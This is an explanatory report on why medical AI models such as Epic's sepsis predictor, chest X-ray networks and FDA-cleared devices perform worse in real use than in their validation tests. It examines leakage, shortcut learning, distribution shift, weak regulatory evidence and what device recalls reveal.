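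The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6 out of 100. The counts show what an AUC of 0.63 meant for the staff.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of its 6,971 alerts were correct (its positive predictive value), so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients, so an alert might have helped only the other 183, or one patient for every 38 alerts.

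### Scores that arrive after the doctor has acted

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap between the two AUCs to how Epic defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model fitted to billing codes as a proxy label predicts which patients clinicians will treat for sepsis, and a patient whose sepsis everyone missed is labeled healthy.

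The timing also caused leakage, which occurs when a test includes information that nobody would have while the prediction could still be useful. If a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics, the score rises a few minutes later, because Epic's first version used antibiotics as an input. If the patient then meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3 pm, the test counts the higher score as almost an hour's warning, even though it rose because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

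Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and calculated the results at three different cutoff times.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
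| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model can therefore look excellent or useless on the same patients. In the last row, the share of correct alerts is about the same as the share of all patients with sepsis, so a doctor learned nothing from an alert. This row matters most in practice because in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

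An AUC of 0.47 may slightly understate how well the model predicts sepsis. Hospitals have less information about a patient early in the stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues fitted a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. They also used each patient's highest score in the period examined, and patients without sepsis probably had more time to reach a high one. But the AUC fell by 0.15 for Epic's model and only 0.09 for the comparison model, which suggests that Epic's model relied more on what doctors were doing.

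Other hospitals had the same delay. In two county emergency departments with a combined 145,885 visits, the median alert came at the moment sepsis began.

### Epic's reply

Epic rejected the Michigan findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company called the analysis hypothetical and said the test left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. According to Epic, a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards need a higher one to reduce false alarms. The company also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

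The argument about thresholds is weak. A different threshold would not have changed the AUC of 0.63. Michigan's hospital used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold also delays alerts. TechTarget describes a study of thresholds from 8 to 10, in which clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold.

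Singh acknowledged that Epic's figures were accurate under the company's own definition of sepsis. At a site that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, the model's AUC was 0.834 across 11,512 hospital stays, and a third of its alerts were correct. The disagreement was over what the model should predict. Predicting which patients will be given a billing code for sepsis is of little use to a hospital that wants to treat sepsis earlier.

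Epic's best argument is that an alert might have saved some of the 183 patients, and a hospital could reasonably accept many false alarms to save a life. But the Michigan study could not show whether staff receiving 38 alerts for each such patient would have acted on the right one.

### Why results differ between hospitals

Leakage and a poor label would make a model disappointing everywhere, but Epic's model also did much worse in some hospitals than in others. A later study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model's AUC there ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). It was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in both of the hospitals with the lowest rates,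 4.0% and 4.8%.

The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. A fast pulse and low blood pressure stand out on a ward of fairly healthy people, but many cancer patients without sepsis have them too. A formula that gives points for these signs therefore ranks patients less well on a cancer ward, even with the same weights, which is an example of distribution shift.

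Distribution shift can also happen within a hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's model before and during the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert more than doubled. Yet Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. A hospital that monitored only the AUC could therefore have missed the rise in alerts.

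Not all of Epic's tools lost so much accuracy outside the company's own tests. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 independent studies of its models and pooled the results for the five models that had more than one study.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
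| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Some of these comparisons are uneven. For example, two of the independent studies of the end-of-life index covered only cancer patients, who are harder to tell apart by risk of death than a general population. The deterioration model's result shows that a model can stay accurate on average, but its AUC varied from 0.63 to 0.85 between groups of patients, so a particular hospital could not have used the average to predict how well the model would work there.

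### The second version

In November 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model fitted to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can refit the model to their own records. In the 2026 study that reported its wide adoption, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before clinicians acted, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90, a clear improvement on the first version's most serious weakness.

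However, the new model's 0.92 is not directly comparable with the 0.63 from Michigan. The earlier study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the new one also included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Few of those people had sepsis, and a model can easily rank them below a seriously ill patient. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to staff. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

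The definition of sepsis also affects the result. Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 (model AUC 0.89), 3,881 under a definition used for public health surveillance (0.85) and 2,366 under one based on US rules for hospital quality (0.94). Sepsis-3, as both studies applied it, also requires evidence that clinicians suspected an infection, such as an order for a culture or antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody recognized would count as not having sepsis, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order both could help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

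Hospitals cannot simply copy one another's thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At that sensitivity, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the share with the old version.

Even the 60% figure is too high. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it catches only 42% of the total.

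The results from Wong and colleagues give hospitals a good reason to replace the old version, though the study did not test whether the new one saves lives. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

### Shortcuts in X-ray images

Epic's developers chose their model's inputs, so outsiders could at least ask whether antibiotics belonged among them. A neural network that analyzes images instead receives all the pixels, without anyone selecting them individually. It may learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the available data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

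Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented an early case of this failure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Maryland. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in training.

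The 0.931 was misleading even for the two original hospitals. The AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined figure could be higher than both because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% of the NIH's. More than 90% of the X-rays labelled as pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH, so you could usually distinguish an X-ray labelled as pneumonia from one that wasn't by knowing which hospital each came from. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

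The network could easily detect which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But most parts of the image were each enough to identify the hospital, probably because of differences in equipment and image processing.

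To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues selected X-rays so that the overall rate stayed at 5% while the rates at the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

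As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the held-out test result improved and performance in Indiana got worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gaps in the last two rows are too large to be due to chance. A developer who looked only at the held-out test would have chosen the model that did worst in Indiana.

The problem remains even when all the data comes from a single hospital. Mount Sinai used one manufacturer's portable scanners on its wards and another's in the emergency department. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The researchers noticed the visible differences between the scanners' images only when they looked through the images by hand.

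### COVID-19 and the limits of external tests

The pandemic made shortcuts more likely because developers needed X-rays of COVID-19 quickly, and often took them from one source and the comparison images from another. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, a 2021 study of this problem, used 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 X-rays, taken before COVID-19 emerged, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. With data like these, a network can separate the groups by anything that differs between the sources, such as the scanner or the patient's position.

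DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks that had appeared accurate at detecting COVID-19 in X-rays failed on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced each prediction, and used a second kind of network to alter images and show what would change the result. Much of the evidence the networks used came from outside the lungs.

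In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts and colleagues searched the wider literature, found 2,212 studies and reviewed in detail the 62 that met their standards. They judged all the models in those 62 studies unfit for clinical use because of flawed methods, biased data or both. In some studies, the comparison images came from children aged one to five, so a network could do well by telling adults from children.

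These findings concern models that developers built in a hurry in 2020, and some later models were less flawed. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* reports an AUC of 0.925 on held-out X-rays from the original source, and 0.839 and 0.798 on two outside sets. The model's maps highlighted damage in the lungs. It was meaningfully less accurate on the outside sets, but it could still rank patients fairly well.

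An external test is good at exposing shortcuts that differ between hospitals but can miss those that hospitals share. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a drain in the chest, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that networks for detecting collapsed lungs did worse on two large datasets when the researchers excluded images with drains. Since doctors everywhere treat the condition with drains, a network that relies on them could pass a test in any hospital. It would then miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need a diagnosis.

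The X-ray network and Epic's model both appear to detect a disease when they are detecting its treatment, a drain in the first case and antibiotics in the second. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that good results on external data do not prove that a model relies on signs of illness.

### Models that tie on the test

Developers may hope that a network will find the disease rather than the shortcut if both are in the data. An invented example shows why the test cannot settle this. Suppose a model scores X-rays with the formula

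score = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

where *a* is 1 if the lung has a cloudy patch, *b* is 1 if staff used a portable scanner, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose also that in the hospital's records everyone with a cloudy patch was too ill to leave bed and had a portable scan, while nobody else did. Then *a* and *b* are equal for every patient, and the score is the same whatever *w* is.

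A model with *w* = 1 uses only the lung, and one with *w* = 0 uses only the type of scanner. Both score perfectly on the held-out records. In a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, the first model still works, but the second flags every patient.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The data and the test do not determine which of many equally good models fitting will produce. Real features rarely match as perfectly as in the example, but the network that Zech and colleagues used had almost seven million weights, so a great many different versions of it could perform almost equally well.

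D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times on photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The models did almost equally well on the ordinary test, but their results differed much more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The researchers found a similar pattern in models that identify skin conditions, whose accuracy varied more from model to model within some skin types than it did overall.

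The 78 points tables for Catalan prisons disagreed about people in the population the researchers tested them on. With underspecification, models may not disagree until they are used in a new hospital. A good external result for one model also doesn't show that an updated version will do well, even if the developer repeats the same procedure, so the new version needs its own test.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

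A model that reads images accurately can also fail because a clinic cannot supply the images it needs. Google's neural network for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored photographs. Thailand has few eye specialists for its millions of people with diabetes. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take weeks. The network could give a result during the visit.

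*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of the system in use at 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Good photographs require a dark room so that the pupils open wide, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

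Google had designed the network to reject poor images because a guess might be wrong. But in the clinics, the study's rules required nurses to refer a patient to a specialist if the network rejected the photograph. Some patients faced a long journey and time off work because of a blurred picture, even when the eye looked healthy to the nurse. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason.

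Slow internet connections also caused delays, because each image had to reach a remote server before the model could assess it. When the connection failed for two hours at one clinic, staff screened only about half of the 200 patients they had expected.

The network's accuracy at reading photographs did transfer to Thailand. A later study by Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, covered 7,651 patients in Thai clinics. The network detected 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for specialists who read the same images, and had nearly the same rate of false alarms. The tests on stored photographs could not have revealed the difficulties in the clinics, because someone had already taken those photographs and removed the worst ones.

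### Do newer imaging models transfer better?

Many recent medical models start from a foundation model, a large network that developers first fit to huge numbers of images without a particular diagnosis in mind. Other teams then adapt it to a specific task with far fewer labelled cases. These models should transfer better, because they have processed images from more places and more kinds of equipment than a network like the one Zech and colleagues built.

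The evidence from pathology, where models examine slides of tissue, is discouraging so far. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten foundation models, which turn each image into a list of numbers. The paper checked whether the images with the lists most similar to a given slide's tended to show the same kind of tissue or to come from the same hospital. A ratio above 1 meant that biology affected these numbers more than the hospital did. Only one model scored above 1, and only slightly.

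This affected diagnoses too. When a classifier built on these models mistook one type of cancer for another, it was often because of similar-looking slides of the wrong cancer from the same hospital. The cause may be as ordinary as the dye a laboratory uses to stain tissue. This is the same kind of shortcut as the metal token in the X-rays, but in models fitted to far more data.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong et al., 2025) extended the work to 20 foundation models and slides from 34 medical centres. All 20 models were sensitive to features unrelated to biology, though some much less than others. Adjusting the models' output to remove differences between hospitals reduced this sensitivity but did not eliminate it. A hospital choosing between two foundation models with similar test results therefore has good reason to prefer the one whose output contains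 less information about where a slide came from.

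## What evidence stands behind AI medical devices on the US market?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device, so a company needs its authorization before selling US hospitals a neural network that reads X-rays. By December 2025 the FDA had authorized 1,357 devices that use AI, 78% of them for radiology. Few of these have a traceable trial in patients, mainly because the usual route to market does not require one.

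### Three routes to market

| Route | Intended for | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already sold | Substantial equivalence to the older device, known as the predicate |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, without relying on a predicate |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness |

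Nearly all AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. This route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective. It may use different technology if the difference does not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness.

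A learned model can therefore count as equivalent to a device that contains no learned model. Suppose an older program marks suspicious spots on mammograms by following rules that engineers wrote by hand, and a company builds a neural network for the same job. The company can run the network on a few hundred stored mammograms, show that it finds as many cancers as the older program with no more false alarms, and argue that the two are equivalent. This is testing-based validation, and it relies on the usual assumptions. It also doesn't show whether patients did better with the older program than without it.

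Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, says that makers of AI devices satisfy the FDA by citing older devices that have no AI. He argues in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) that the traditional approach cannot ensure that AI devices are safe and effective.

The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an even older device, so one weakly tested device can support a long line of successors. Small losses can also add up. Suppose the first device has a sensitivity of 90%, and each later test is just precise enough to rule out a drop of more than three percentage points from the device's predicate. The fourth successor's sensitivity could be as low as 78%, although every device passed its test. Newer devices may well be better than their predicates, but these comparisons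 do not guarantee it.

Companies that use the 510(k) route often do some clinical testing, usually on old records. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* examined what companies reported for devices in one specialty. Of the 61 that went through conventional 510(k) review, 72% had a retrospective analysis, 8% had a formal prospective trial and 20% had no clinical testing.

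Because the rules require so little, much depends on how closely the FDA's reviewers examine each application. Former staff told Reuters that a team of AI scientists at the agency used to try to "break" the models by testing them in varied clinical situations. The team had about 40 people in early 2025, then lost about 15 in the Trump administration's staff cuts. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting specialists.

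### Hospital software outside device regulation

Some software that influences treatment does not have to take any of these routes. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded certain decision aids from the definition of a device, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance. Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

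1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It uses medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss when making decisions, such as symptoms, diagnoses and certain test results.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

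A neural network that reads X-rays fails the first condition, as does Google's eye-screening system, which analyses photographs of the retina. Whether software that works from the patient record counts as a device often depends on how quickly someone must act. In a town hall for industry, transcribed as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials gave the example of a program that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's information. They classed it as a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and leaves little time to check the reasoning. The Epic Sepsis Model seems to fit this description.

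The 2026 guidance relaxes the treatment of less urgent scores. A program that gives a single answer, such as one risk score, fails the third condition and is legally a device. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. A score for future heart trouble based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for this exception, but a score for heart trouble in the next 24 hours does not, even if it uses the same inputs. According to the copy of the guidance published as Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a program that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant can also qualify, but one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements cannot.

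The exemption relies on clinicians to catch bad advice. The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, which patients the data came from and what information is missing for the current patient. These descriptions could help a doctor notice that the software lacks a recent blood test result, or that nobody tested it on children. They would not help much with a wrong weight in the model, which a busy doctor would be no more likely to notice than the Dutch probation officers who used OxRec.

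Exempt software also has less of a public record. The audits and recall studies described below don't include it because they cover only products on the FDA's list of authorized AI devices.

### Three devices with patient outcomes

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for public evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025.

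| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial had a patient-centred outcome if its main measure was something like death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to carry out daily activities. Diagnostic accuracy did not count, nor did faster work unless it was tied to a clinical event.

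Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect outcome. Only nine had more than 500 participants, and only three reported results by race or ethnicity. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials, while cardiology had 126 devices and 12 trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective, but they class four as retrospective in their breakdown.

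These counts depend heavily on how the researchers linked devices to trials. They ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and company names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also used a separate program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then searched PubMed for papers tagged with those numbers.

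This method can miss a trial that the company left out of its summary, or one that started after clearance, too late to be included. The product may also appear in a paper only as "a deep learning algorithm", or the paper may lack the registration number. Some summaries were not available in full, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Large randomized trials of medical AI do exist, such as MASAI in Swedish breast screening.

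An earlier count suggests that the audit could have missed many studies. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, researchers found 148 authorized AI devices with prospective validation, 22 of them tested in randomized trials. The researchers defined prospective broadly, counting any test on data collected after the study began. Still, 148 devices is hard to reconcile with the audit's 34 unless many studies cannot be found through registration numbers.

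The title's claim that only three devices were "actually tested" is therefore stronger than the method supports, because the audit shows only that its search could trace patient outcomes for three. But the general conclusion would hold even if the count were far too low. If the search found only one in ten of the devices with such a trial, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of the total.

Some of the other 98% may not have needed a trial. The FDA's list includes scanners and other equipment in which AI plays a supporting role, and few people would demand a mortality trial for software that sharpens images. The case for a trial is stronger when a device influences diagnosis or treatment, because the benefit then depends on what clinicians do with the result. The audit did not sort all 1,357 devices by risk or by how independently they operate, so it cannot show what share should have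 had a trial but did not. It also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which often have limited clinical evidence too.

Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the shortage of evidence mainly to incentives. Investors value a start-up for obtaining clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown that it helps. A trial in several hospitals requires connecting the software to different record systems and training staff at each hospital. By the time the trial ends, the company may have replaced the version it tested. The shortage also affects patients in poorer countries, where developers use US clearance to market devices that those countries have little capacity to test.

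### What recalls reveal

If devices reach the market with little evidence, some of their faults should later lead to recalls. In a recall, a company removes a product from use or corrects it, for instance with a software update. Companies usually start recalls themselves.

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Each event pairs one recall number with one device, so a single fault that affected five products could count as five events.

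Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of authorization, about twice the share in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. This comparison measures when recalls happen, not how often. It may also slightly exaggerate how early AI devices are recalled, because many of them were new. For a device cleared at the start of 2024, any recall by November would have come within a year.

The first year is still the riskiest when Lee and colleagues account for how long each device has been on the market. They estimate that 3.4% of devices have their first recall in that year, another 3.1% in the next two years combined and 1.7% in the two years after that. Most devices go five years without a recall.

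Lee and colleagues also compared devices by the testing described in their FDA summaries. After adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if 4% of the devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of the others would be.

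Company type had an even stronger association with recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear, and have bigger departments for finding and reporting them.

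### Does missing evidence cause recalls?

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorization until a recall or the end of August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorization. In the raw counts, devices without a reported clinical study had more recalls, as Lee and colleagues also found, but the counts also suggest another explanation for the difference.

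| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

A scanner with built-in AI has many parts that can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. If companies more often get such machines cleared without a clinical study, because each closely resembles an earlier model, then recalls will be more common among devices without studies even if the studies don't prevent recalls.

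An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of software-only devices are recalled, whether or not anyone has studied them. If hardware makes up 60% of the unstudied devices and 20% of the studied ones, then 8% of the unstudied devices are recalled, compared with 4% of the studied ones. The rate is twice as high only because more of the unstudied devices contain hardware.

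Unlike Lee and colleagues, Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, along with more than 20 other characteristics, and the link between missing evidence and recalls became much weaker. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that at any given time their recall rate was an estimated 39% higher than for devices with a reported study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a rate 16% lower to one three and a half times as high. For devices that combined software with hardware, the ratio was 4.45, with an interval of 1.92 to 10.66.

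Ren and colleagues list missing information among the factors associated with recalls, but they counted a factor if there was at least an 80% probability that it was associated with a higher risk of recall, which leaves up to a one-in-five chance of no increase. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, with intervals of roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%.

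Clinical studies may still help prevent recalls, because a real effect would be hard to detect with only 43 recalled devices and so many characteristics to adjust for. The statistical method also pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. A good study could plausibly expose a fault before sale, and a company that runs one may also be more careful in other ways. The recall data cannot separate these explanations, and the association is too weak to establish that missing evidence causes recalls.

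A poor clinical study may miss a device's problems. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier analysis of the same 903 devices, reports that study design details were available for only four of the 13 recalled devices that had a reported clinical study.

Ren and colleagues found a stronger but still uncertain association with reports of problems in how people used a device (hazard ratio 3.33; 0.97 to 10.71). This is less informative than it looks because a fault can prompt both a problem report and a recall. The analysis recorded whether anyone had reported a problem by August 2024, not whether the report came before the recall.

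### How many recalls concern the learned model?

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the recorded causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Software problems accounted for 75 (46%), compared with 9% of recalls among other 510(k) devices. Most of the 75 were categorized as "software design". The FDA's recall categories do not show what evidence stands behind the devices.

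The software category could include both a neural network that misses tumours and an ordinary program that attaches a scan to the wrong patient's file. No category is specific to learned models. Companies were still investigating another 37 recalls. The other 50 (31%) had different recorded causes, such as device design or manufacturing. The share of recalls that involved the learned model could therefore be anywhere from very small to about two thirds. The upper figure assumes that every software recall and every unexplained one involved the model.

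Lee and colleagues sorted recalls by their effects and classified 109 of 182 as diagnostic or measurement errors. Such errors may reflect a failure of prediction, but a faulty sensor or a contaminated chemical can also produce a wrong measurement.

A low recall rate is weak evidence that a learned model predicts well, because recall records probably miss many of these models' weaknesses. Users notice when a machine stops working, but when a model misses a few more cancers than it should, each case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Only a study of many patients would reveal the pattern, as one did for the first Epic Sepsis Model. A company may also improve a model through a routine update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues' count excludes such updates.

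### The TruDi sinus-surgery reports

Manufacturers, hospitals and others also report malfunctions and injuries to the FDA. Reuters used these reports to investigate the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during operations inside the head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. According to the company, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

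Before the update, TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the update, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

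Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The same surgeon performed both operations and had been a paid consultant to Acclarent.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any alleged injury. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026.

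Reports rose sharply after the update, from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years). But the reports do not include the number of operations that used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after the update, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. A fair comparison would also need to account for differences between patients and any other changes made to the system at the same time.

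The reports sent to the FDA add further uncertainty. Several can describe the same incident, and many lack detail or have sections removed to protect trade secrets. Publicity about a device can prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored. Some injuries go unreported, especially if nobody suspects the device. The FDA warns that the reports alone cannot be used to assign blame.

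Even if TruDi caused some of the injuries, the learned model might not have been responsible. Most of the complaints are about the displayed position of the instruments, and a navigation system has to track instruments with or without AI. The public descriptions of the update mention anatomy and route planning. A fault in either could conceivably mislead a surgeon, but telling it apart from a tracking error would require technical records from the operation.

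The wider database has the same limitations. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed those cases and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or problems displaying the data, but declined to explain each case fully.

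## How much testing would be enough?

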